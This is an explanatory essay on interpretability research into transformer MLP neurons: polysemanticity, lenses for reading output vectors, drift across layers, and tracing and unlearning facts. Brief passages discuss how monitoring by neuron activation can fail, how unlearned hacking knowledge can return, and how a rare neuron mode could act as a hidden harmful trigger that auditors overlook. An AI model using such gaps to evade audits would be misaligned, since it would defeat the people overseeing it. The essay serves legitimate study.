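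There are also theoretical reasons to expect little mixing. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition in both places would cause too much interference. Superposition is also harder to avoid in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If each part has one function, there are enough neurons that none has to perform two. The compound-word neurons count against this view, at least in the early layers of the models that Gurnee and colleagues examined.

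### Does an answer about outputs meet an objection about inputs?

Output vectors avoid the two problems of the older studies. We can never be sure that a list of what makes a neuron fire is complete, because unexamined text might contain a rare trigger. But a rare trigger can change only the sign and size of what the neuron adds, not its direction. Switching to another collection of text doesn't change the output vector either, although it may slightly change the J-lens used to read it.

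Reading outputs also makes circuits easier to analyze. A connection runs from the output of one neuron to the input of another. If each neuron has five triggers but the first adds only one thing, there are five possible connections, one for each trigger of the second, instead of the 25 that worried Olah and colleagues.

The objection still holds for detection, though. A neuron that adds "John" to texts about password cracking and to texts about the Gospels may have a clear output, but someone monitoring for password cracking can't tell from its activation which subject came up. They would need more than one neuron or some knowledge of the context. Shone and Dunlap have shown that a neuron can be readable without being a reliable sign of any one subject, which is a narrower claim than saying that polysemanticity was a mistake.

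Not everyone at Anthropic stopped describing neurons as polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson still did so in August 2026, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, on the grounds that each activation contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. This is compatible with a fixed output vector, because later parts of the model can use the same vector in different ways, much as the word "John" leads to different continuations in a sermon and in a hacking manual.

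The size of a neuron's activation might matter more than the picture of a fixed vector suggests. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviors at four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered toward one task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated third task. A neuron also scales a fixed vector, and a layer adds thousands of these vectors together, so in principle the same thing could happen there. But Hewitt's vectors were optimized to behave this way, so they show that it's possible, not that ordinary neurons do it often.

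### What counts as one concept

Gurnee and colleagues found a good test case in neurons that always fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. Reading the neurons' output vectors with a method like the logit lens, they found that the vectors raise the probability of most capitalized tokens, especially words such as "However" and "Finally," and lower that of most lowercase ones. The vectors also promote a few lowercase words, including "amazon" and "wordpress," probably because a period can be part of a web address. A judge who saw only the promoted words could reasonably count two unrelated concepts, sentence openings and website names, while a judge who also knew when the neurons fire might count one, whatever tends to follow a period.

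The problem also exists on the input side. The same study found a neuron that was an excellent detector of research paper titles, but these made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section titles. Tigges and colleagues note that calling a neuron polysemantic can depend on whether such categories are counted as one meaning or two, so they classify neurons mainly by the role they play in the model's computations. They still conclude that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

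A more precise definition of "concept" might not solve this, because a vector need not contain a definite number of concepts. Suppose a model stores 500 cities in a 20-dimensional space, where each dimension is an attribute such as coldness, size or nearness to the sea. Oslo is one combination of these attributes. One part of the model detects that combination to recall that Oslo is in Norway. Another uses only the coldness to work out whether a character in a story needs a coat. The model uses both Oslo and coldness as concepts, but its activations aren't the sum of all the concepts it uses, because the vector for Oslo already includes the attributes and adding them again would count them twice. A neuron that outputs this vector can be correctly described as adding either one concept, Oslo, or 20 concepts, its attributes.

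This weakens the 1% figure less than one might expect. The J-lens scores every token separately, so "Oslo" and "cold" can both rank high, and most judges would call them related. But the same coldness might also affect passages about refrigerators or unfriendly people, which have nothing to do with Norway. So the figure measures how often judges find the words in a reading unrelated, not how many uses the model makes of the vector.

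### Weak activations and hidden concepts

Weak activations often reveal a neuron's unrelated triggers, but they affect the model's outputs less than strong activations do. A weakly active neuron adds a small amount of the same vector it adds when strongly active, or of that vector's opposite, so it can't add a new concept. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B increased the model's loss by only 2.9%.

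Many activations can still remain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 per token. If 1% of these added two unrelated concepts, every token would have almost 2,900 mixed contributions. Such a rate may be much less reassuring to someone trying to account for everything a model does than to someone reading one neuron.

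The J-lens can also miss a second concept, since some of what a neuron adds may not correspond to any word. If a neuron promotes "John" and also helps track quotation marks, the J-lens might show only "John," and the neuron would count as having one meaning. In a short forum post, Pranav Viswanath describes splitting vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephant" into a part the J-lens captures and a remainder, then injecting each into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model immediately reported the first part. It denied noticing the remainder, but the remainder still influenced its behavior. This work is preliminary, but it suggests that the part of a neuron's output vector that the J-lens doesn't capture can also affect the model's behavior.

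Early layers combine several of these difficulties. Gurnee and colleagues found the clearest signs of superposition in the first quarter of the MLP layers, which in Llama-3.1-8B would be eight layers with about 115,000 neurons. The J-lens is also noisiest there. An early neuron that responds to both "social security" and "prime factors" may well add a mixture of the two, because it has one fixed vector for both phrases. But a phrase that the model has only just assembled from its tokens has little direct connection to the words it is about to output, so a lens that scores upcoming words could easily show neither concept. A low rate of mixing is therefore more convincing in the middle and late layers than in the early layers, where the older evidence of mixing is strongest.

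## Comparing neurons in different layers

Every layer of Llama-3.1-8B reads from and adds to the same 4,096 numbers, so researchers can calculate the similarity between the output vectors of a neuron in layer 10 and a neuron in layer 25. The second objection to studying neurons is that this similarity may mean little, because identical vectors could promote unrelated words in different layers, much as "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. If a vector meant the same thing in every layer, researchers could search all 459,000 neurons for those that add something like "John" and treat them as a group.

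By design, a transformer's layers share a residual stream and only add to it, so a vector that a neuron adds in layer 10 is still part of the sum in layer 25 unless a layer in between cancels it. If later layers did not respond to the vector, it would reach the output unchanged and promote the same words whichever layer had added it. But they do respond, and their responses could change which words it promotes.

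### Early evidence of drift

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, started from the failures of the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. In the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They blamed this partly on "representational drift," meaning that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. Their tuned lens translates the state **h** of the residual stream before reading it:

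translated state = *A***h** + **b**.

The tuned lens gives each layer its own matrix *A* and offset **b**, trained to make the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicted text much better than the logit lens in every model family tested.

The researchers also measured drift more directly in Pythia 12B, another open model. For each layer, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies from token to token and which coordinates vary together. Two coordinates with extreme values dominated the comparison from layer 4 onward. With those removed, the matrices were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were, often with a sharp change at the final layer.

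This looks like evidence that the coordinates change their meaning, but a change in what the model is representing would produce the same result. Here is a made-up model with two coordinates:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | weather | sport | 4 and 1 |
| Layer 25, if the content changes | weather | sport | 1 and 4 |
| Layer 25, if the code changes | sport | weather | 1 and 4 |

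The similarity between layers 10 and 25 is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (4² + 1²), or about 0.47, in both the middle and bottom rows. In the middle row, each coordinate keeps its meaning, but sport now varies more than weather. In the bottom row, the two concepts have swapped coordinates. Only the bottom row would be a problem for someone comparing neurons, and covariance can't distinguish it from the middle row.

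The tuned lens's success is also ambiguous evidence that layers encode information differently. The offset **b** makes up for whatever the later layers add on average, which is unrelated to any difference in encoding. The matrix *A* can also learn some of the later layers' work. If those layers usually respond to "Eiffel" by adding "Paris," a matrix trained to match the final prediction will learn to add "Paris" too. It is then predicting what the model will compute next, although it appears to be translating between encodings.

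Some of the logit lens's failures even suggest a stable code. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word was often the token that the model had just read. That token is a poor prediction of the next one, but it isn't gibberish. Probably the state still mostly represented the current word and the lens decoded it correctly.

Belrose and colleagues also found that a translator from one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy, so the change between layers is gradual. The loss was larger where the covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78).

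### Features that appear and disappear

Researchers have also tried to follow individual features through a model. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used 12 sparse autoencoders for the smallest version of GPT-2, one per layer, each with 24,576 features. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and counted a feature as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature in the next layer. One feature for the word "panic" was passed on six times in a row, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers.

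These correlations compare when features fire, not their directions, so they can't show that a direction has changed its meaning. Some of the new features were derived from old ones. In layer 2, a feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features also fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The autoencoders could also have exaggerated the turnover by leaving out features that were still present. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's state that its autoencoder had failed to reproduce, and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged.

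Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, examined how such changes happen. They looked for triples in which a feature already in the residual stream and a feature that the MLP layer adds together predict a third feature in the result. They then removed the MLP layer's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the third feature changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a very small model, they found 38,125 strong triples. In 88% of them, the resulting feature's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with each of the other two. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

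This can happen without any change of code. The sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, even though their meanings haven't changed. Someone who matched features by direction alone would wrongly conclude that the old ones had vanished. The share was 54% in a check of the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in the larger Gemma-3-4B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models, although the two experiments also used different layers and autoencoders.

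Separate dictionaries make all these comparisons awkward, and two groups have tried to avoid using them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for several layers jointly and gives each feature its own direction in each layer. A feature can therefore be treated as the same across layers even if its direction changes. But crosscoders may follow features less well than they appear to. *fmxcoders*, a paper proposing a modified version, reports that only one or two layers on average drive a feature's activation in a standard crosscoder, even when the feature seems to be spread evenly over many.

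Lawson and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, instead trained a single autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers, so that a feature has the same direction in every layer. They then repeated the experiment after translating each layer's state with a tuned lens. If layers differed mainly in their code, translation should have kept many more features active from one layer to the next. To the researchers' surprise, it made no obvious difference. The tuned lens is an imperfect translator, as the "Eiffel" example suggests, so this result doesn't rule out a change of code, but it makes that less likely to be the main reason why features are active in some layers and not others.

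### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap test the directions themselves by adding a neuron's output to the residual stream at a different layer and checking whether it still makes the model more likely to produce words for the same concept. In the made-up model above, adding the vector (1, 0) at layer 25 would promote words about weather if only the content had changed, and words about sport if the code had changed.

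The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that most of the moved outputs still raised the words for the original concept. Shone and Dunlap conclude that neurons write in an "approximately fixed basis across layers," where a basis is a set of coordinates. This result is better evidence about the code than the older measurements because it depends on what the model does with a vector, not on which vectors are present.

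The older findings also fit the view that directions keep their meaning across layers while the concepts in use change. Each layer's neurons respond to what earlier layers have added and then add fixed vectors of their own, so the state represents different things after every layer. Droste and colleagues observed this dependence on earlier layers. When they removed features from the residual stream, the feature that the MLP layer had been adding changed strongly in 92% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs they tested. On this view, features can appear and disappear at every layer, and covariance can drift, without any neuron's output vector changing its meaning.

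The transfer result is more informative when the output moves farther. The John neuron is in layer 28 of 32. Moving its output to layer 30 tests very little, because there are so few layers in between that could process it differently. Moving it to layer 12 exposes it to 16 more layers, any of which could turn it into something else. The residual stream is also larger at some layers than at others, so the same vector can have a weaker effect at one layer than at another, and a transfer might fail only because the vector was too small for the new layer.

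Even a successful transfer is limited evidence. A vector that promotes "John" from layer 12 might do so mainly by passing straight down the residual stream to the output, with little effect on the neurons along the way. Researchers could then safely compare neurons in different layers by the words they promote, but they couldn't conclude that a neuron in layer 13 detects "John" in the same way as one in layer 29. They need to know whether it does to trace how neurons influence one another, so they also have to examine the neurons' input weights.

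### How similar are the layers of other models?

Elie's measurements on open models provide an outside check, though a rough one, since he says he isn't an expert in the field. An AI agent did most of the work. For each layer, it used the J-lens to find the direction that promotes each of 4,096 common tokens, then made a table of how strongly each direction points along each of the others. It compared the tables of different layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two tables have the same pattern. Two separate estimates for the same model scored about 0.997, and two different models at matching depths scored around 0.5 to 0.7.

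In Qwen3-1.7B, the layers formed three blocks, and layers in the same block had similar tables. One block was near the input, a long one was in the middle, and a small one was near the output. This is roughly what one would expect if neurons kept their meaning across most layers but not all. Belrose and colleagues found a sharp change at the final layer of Pythia 12B, which also suggests that the end of a model is different.

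However, CKA ignores coordinates by design. If every direction in layer 20 were the corresponding direction in layer 10 turned by 90 degrees, the two tables would be identical and the score would be 1, but a vector from layer 10 would promote the wrong words in layer 20. A high score therefore doesn't show that the layers share a coordinate system, though a low score is evidence that they don't. Shone and Dunlap's transfers do test whether the layers share one.

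The same measurements suggest why the word "approximately" matters in the Fellows' conclusion. The 4,096 token directions effectively span only 200 to 600 independent ones, because related words point in similar directions. A neuron's output vector could therefore change a fair amount between layers and still promote words for the same concept. An approximate match is good enough for grouping neurons by topic, but a researcher would need a stricter test to tell whether two neurons both add "John" and not just some male name.

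A vector can also promote the same word at two depths but have different effects. In Elie's nudging experiments, the share of the immediate effect that carried over to the next token dropped abruptly about 60 to 70% of the way through each model. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves similarly, the drop is around layers 19 to 22. A neuron in layer 10 and one in layer 25 might then both promote "John," but the one in layer 10 could influence the text for many tokens, while the one in layer 25 would mostly affect the next word.

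## Tracing a fact through many neurons

The third objection is that a single fact may depend on hundreds of neurons, even if neurons keep their meaning from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap accept that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they argue that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable, because those neurons generally represent related concepts.

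### Looking up an athlete

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a language model looks up an athlete's sport from the athlete's name. They used the names of about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and found that five early MLP layers could do the lookup. A cut-down version of the model that relied on these layers gave the right sport 86% of the time.

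Suppose a neuron adds a score for a person's first name to a score for their surname, and fires when the sum passes a threshold. If it fires on the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the two pairs of names have the same total score. The model therefore can't recognize basketball players with one such neuron working directly from the raw names, and has to combine the two parts of each name first.

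The team tested whether some neurons each recognize a few full names and supply everything the model knows about those people. Using nine facts about Michael Jordan, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average value, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each answer. The effects on different facts were mostly very weakly correlated, whereas if the same neurons supplied all nine facts, a neuron that mattered for one should have mattered for the others. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

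The team did find one neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text it also fired on the "External" in "External Links" and the "goal" in "goalkeeping," so the team doubted that it had a single meaning. A commenter pointed out that the neuron also suppresses American football, which has no goalkeepers, so its response to "goal" may make sense. This doesn't explain "External Links," but Shone and Dunlap now apply the same kind of reasoning, based on a neuron's effect on the model's output, to neurons in general.

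The Google DeepMind team judged that it had mostly failed at its ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the lookup.

### Adding up weak evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied a later stage, when the model uses what it has looked up to answer a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of." They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model, and examined its attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. Some heads attended to "Colosseum" and added things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attended to "country" and added the names of many countries, whatever the subject was. A third group did both. At the last token of the prompt, the MLP layers also boosted many answers of the right type without favoring the correct one. The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the question add support for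 it.

An individual part can add information that is irrelevant to the prompt. One head added "basketball" even on a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a made-up model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, which means yes, while 8 and 9 both score −0.5, which means no. Neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6, but both circuits and their sum are easy to understand.

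If facts work this way, they may still be readable when spread over many parts. But the study measured only whole MLP layers, and the researchers guessed that single neurons would boost narrower sets of answers. In November 2025, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues) still described the mechanisms behind fact storage as unclear.

### Switching off neurons in growing numbers

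Shone and Dunlap trace facts at the level of single neurons. The procedure is to find the neurons that support a correct answer, read what each one adds, and then ablate them in growing numbers while watching the probability of the answer's first token. The J-lens provides a natural measure of support. If a neuron has activation *a* and output vector **w**, and **e** is the unembedding row for the answer's first token, then

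support ≈ *a* × (**e** · *J***w**).

For the John neuron, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron supports "John." This is an estimate, for the same reasons that any J-lens reading is. Ablating the neurons tests whether the model depends on them.

Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, the researchers had to intervene on between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the answer. The probability of the first token fell gradually as they intervened on more neurons. If the model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in the John example, this was between 0.01% and 0.06% of its 458,752 neurons. That small share is consistent with the sparse neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found. A person could read the word lists for 273 neurons, but couldn't correct one of these facts by changing a single neuron.

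Xinzhiyuan doesn't give a count for the other three facts. Erasing them may have required removing fewer than 44 neurons or more than 273, or the answers may have survived every removal. A fact that disappears when five neurons are removed is close to having a location, while one that survives the removal of every neuron in its trace must also depend on something the trace missed. Shone and Dunlap's statement that it "usually" takes many neurons slightly favors the possibility that these facts needed fewer than 44.

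The counts also depend on how large a lead the model initially gave the answer. Suppose 200 neurons each add 0.05 to the answer's score and nothing to its only rival's, and the answer leads by 6 points. Its probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁶), or about 99.8%. Switching off one neuron lowers this by roughly a hundredth of a percentage point, which would be easy to mistake for no effect. Switching off 60 lowers it to 95%, and switching off 100 lowers it to 73%. The two answers become equally likely when 120 are off. If the initial lead had been 3 points, switching off 60 would have made them equally likely. So a fact that takes 273 neurons might be more spread out than one that takes 44, or it might have started with a larger lead. Later layers may also partly compensate for the missing neurons, which would raise the counts. The Google DeepMind team raised this problem about its own ablations.

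An answer can also disappear because the ablation has broken the model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking just five units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.88 to about 1.5 million. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among.) The paper's definition of a neuron is broader than Shone and Dunlap's, but many of the critical units were in the down projections of MLP layers. A model in that state would fail a test of any fact, so a trace needs a control, such as checking that the model still answers unrelated questions with the same neurons switched off.

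### From García Márquez to Borges

One trace suggests that the damage can be quite specific. The researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. According to Xinzhiyuan, the model then named the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, who fit the remaining clues, instead of the Colombian writer Gabriel García Márquez.

Shone and Dunlap write that models recall facts "through several interpretable paths." A path here is a route from something in the prompt, through neurons that add a related concept, to the answer. With made-up numbers, three paths could produce the switch to Borges:

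| What the path adds | García Márquez | Borges | Tolstoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is a writer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin American literature | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| This particular novel | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | 9 | 6 | 2 |

With all three paths intact, García Márquez has a probability of 95% among these candidates. Without the path for the particular novel, the scores are 5, 6 and 2, and Borges leads with 72%. If the path for Latin American literature is also removed, the three writers are tied. The wrong answer is therefore evidence of which paths still work. Borges never wrote a novel, so the remaining support was probably for Latin American literature in general, or for famous writers from the region, with little weight on the book being a novel.

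Shone and Dunlap conjecture that some hallucinations (confident false statements) may arise in the same way. If the model lacks the specific fact, the more general paths still favor a plausible answer. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that add names of the right type regardless of the subject, which makes this conjecture believable. A question about an obscure novel would presumably still activate paths for "writer" and for the region where the novel is set.

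But this is a conjecture. Borges appeared because researchers had interfered with a model that otherwise answered correctly. One could test the idea by tracing false answers that models give without interference. If the conjecture is right, the general paths would be active and the specific one weak or absent. Other hallucinations may have different causes, such as a strong but false association from the training text.

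### Is the trace complete?

If the J-lens helped to choose the neurons in a trace, it is less surprising that they have related meanings. A neuron that scores highly because it promotes "Gabriel" will probably also promote other Spanish names, so its word list will look related to the answer almost automatically. The result would be more impressive if researchers picked the neurons by their effect on the answer before reading them, or if they showed how often a judge finds a relation between the same fact and randomly chosen active neurons.

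Methods for choosing neurons can also go badly wrong. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested neurons selected with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output. Researchers have used this method to find "knowledge neurons," which supposedly store facts. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer on 17 of 20 prompts, by as much as 24.3 percentage points, and clearly lowered it on only one. The method also selected many of the same neurons for unrelated facts. On average, more than seven of the 20 neurons selected for each prompt belonged to one group of 27 "routing" neurons, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. A list like this could look convincing if no one tested it by switching the neurons off. The traces pass that test, at least for the 15 facts, because removing the neurons made the right answer less likely.

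Passing this test doesn't show that the list of neurons is complete. *CLUE* (2025), a paper on unlearning, discusses circuits in which either of two routes is enough to produce the answer. If one route fails, the other still works, so neither seems important when tested alone, and methods based on gradients often miss such routes. Neurons can back each other up in the same way. Suppose ten neurons support an answer on a given prompt, and ten others would take over only if the first ten were off. A trace of the intact model would find only the first ten. Removing more and more neurons helps expose the backups, but only if the researcher checks which neurons support the answer after each removal.

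A trace of one prompt can also miss the same fact in another form. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the recall circuit they found runs in one direction, from subject to answer. They suggest that this partly explains the "reversal curse," in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. So after someone removes García Márquez as the answer to a question about the novel, the model may still name the novel when asked what he wrote. The trace also measures only the answer's first token, so a change in wording may look like a lost fact. If the model answers "Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez," the probability of "Gabriel" as the first token would be lower even though the model still has the fact.

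Neurons are also only part of the computation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, attention heads carry much of the information from the subject to the end of the prompt. Attention heads have no neurons in the sense used here, so even a perfect list of neurons would leave out how the model selected the relevant fact from everything it had looked up.

### Could someone edit just one fact?

The counts make it unlikely that each fact has its own neurons. If every fact needed 273 neurons of its own, Llama-3.1-8B would have room for only about 1,700 facts, or about 10,400 at 44 neurons each. The model stores far more facts than that, so most neurons must be involved in many facts. The neurons' related meanings also suggest that facts share neurons. A neuron that adds "Latin American literature" is easy to read because its concept is general, which probably also makes it useful for questions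 about Borges, Neruda and Vargas Llosa.

The nine facts about Michael Jordan depended on largely different neurons, so editing one fact about a person may leave the others mostly intact. But the baseball neuron mattered for baseball players in general, so an edit might also affect similar facts about other people. Removing García Márquez as the author of a novel, for example, might harm the model's answers about other Latin American writers more than its answers about his birthplace. Testing this would require asking the edited model both kinds of question.

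Earlier attempts to edit facts had similar difficulties. The ROME method changes a fact by altering the weights of an MLP layer that an analysis called causal tracing has identified as important for it. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes later experiments in which editing weights elsewhere changed a fact just as well. Local edits were also often incomplete or had unintended effects. Chughtai and colleagues mention evidence that ROME may only add a "loud" new fact that drowns out the old one. If so, knowing where a fact can be changed doesn't reveal where the model stores it, and a changed answer doesn't prove that the old fact is gone, which is also a problem for unlearning.

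The model might not even need to store the fact directly. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes how a model could rebuild a deleted fact from others that it still knows. The paper measures the strength of such a chain by its weakest link:

confidence in a chain = the lowest confidence among the facts in it.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that *One Hundred Years of Solitude* is set in the town of Macondo, and 80% confident that García Márquez invented Macondo. The chain from the novel through Macondo to García Márquez then has a strength of 80%, the lower of the two, even if an edit has reduced the model's direct confidence that he wrote the novel to almost nothing. To block this route, an editor also has to weaken the model's confidence in one of the two facts about Macondo, although neither was supposed to change.

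## Checking the claim on other and larger models

Shone and Dunlap's John neuron is in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their safety tests use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reports that each model in the unlearning tests has about 460,000 neurons, which matches Llama-3.1-8B. These models are small, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while the largest open models have trillions. Most of the evidence on other models comes from Goodfire, where Cammarata and his colleagues also argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

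### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata published estimates for Qwen3-32B, a model with about four times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. He counts each neuron as two poles, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the other 2 to 4%.

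These shares do not translate directly into shares of neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole. Such a neuron could still do two different things, depending on the sign of its activation.

The estimate supports the Fellows' first finding, that neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts, but it measures something different from their 1% figure. Shone and Dunlap counted how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, whereas Cammarata counts a pole's jobs across all the contexts where it is active. In his count, the negative pole of the John neuron could have one job, promoting "John," or two, one for software and one for the Gospels.

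Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against relying on the exact numbers, which he included partly because early readers of his essay felt lost without numbers. The result depends on how many weak activations one includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

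The auditing tool also mistakenly assigned the Titanic neuron some unrelated functions because it examined only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat." The mistake made the neuron look less coherent than it was. Shone and Dunlap attribute the same kind of mistake to earlier work on neurons.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and then from that to something else. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy," later also "diy," and eventually the phrase "do it yourself," where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, although each step between them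 makes sense.

Superposition predicts a different pattern, in which concepts share a neuron because they rarely occur together, not because they are related. Many groupings would then work almost equally well, so you could infer very little about a neuron's other triggers from knowing one of them.

Part of Cammarata's case comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier behind the early examples of superposition. When he and his colleagues first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He has since trained versions with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories rather than combinations of unrelated things. For example,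 a smaller network represented cars in general where a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from the combination of dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

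The retrained networks are good evidence that a poor architecture, rather than a shortage of neurons, can make a layer messy. They are weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more rare facts than an image classifier does. Recursive generalization could also make unrelated triggers look related, because an imaginative judge could connect almost any two in three or four steps. Watching a neuron acquire its triggers in order during training, as Cammarata has done, helps guard against this. Another check would be to give judges triggers from two randomly chosen neurons and see how often they find an equally convincing chain.

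### Removing 92% of the expert activations

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in Goodfire's November 2026 technical paper. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, which is active on every token. A dense model, such as Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-8B, uses all its neurons for every token.

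In each layer, the selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 3,776, or 92.2%, to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If the loss was 2.0 before the ablation, an increase of 2.9% brings it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token falls from *e*⁻², or 13.5%, to *e*⁻²·⁰⁵⁸, or 12.8%.

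Even a small difference in loss like this one can take a lot of extra training to achieve. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, recommends asking how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. He was writing about sparse autoencoders, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times as much training compute would lower the loss by 0.1. A rise of 0.058 then corresponds to a factor of 10⁰·⁵⁸, or about 3.8, so the ablated model would predict as well as one trained with about a quarter of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that the right curve for this conversion is usually hard to find, so such a figure is only a rough guide.

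An average can also hide damage to a particular ability. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. In a gated neuron, these occur when both **g** · **x** and **u** · **x** are negative, so they are usually weak. Their role in reasoning suggests that some weak activations matter more than the change in average loss indicates.

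This experiment shows that a model can do without most of its activations on any one token, which makes it more practical to study the rest. It doesn't test what the remaining neurons mean, so on its own it supports none of the Fellows' three findings.

### Grouping a neuron's activations by their role

Tigges and colleagues get a result closer to the first finding when they sort each neuron's activations into modes. They trace which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected. Activations with similar causes and effects belong to the same mode, even if the texts look different. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with much larger effects than the others.

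This analysis could help settle whether the John neuron has one meaning or two. If different neurons activated it for the apostle and for the password-cracking tool, and different neurons used its output in each case, it would have two modes despite having one output vector.

The analysis also weights modes by their effect, which makes sense for explaining ordinary behavior but could make a rare danger easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. If that mode were instead a hidden trigger for harmful behavior, an auditor would care about it even if it seldom occurred.

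### Predicting activations from a description

The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. In the first test of these descriptions, called detection, a judge model received a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

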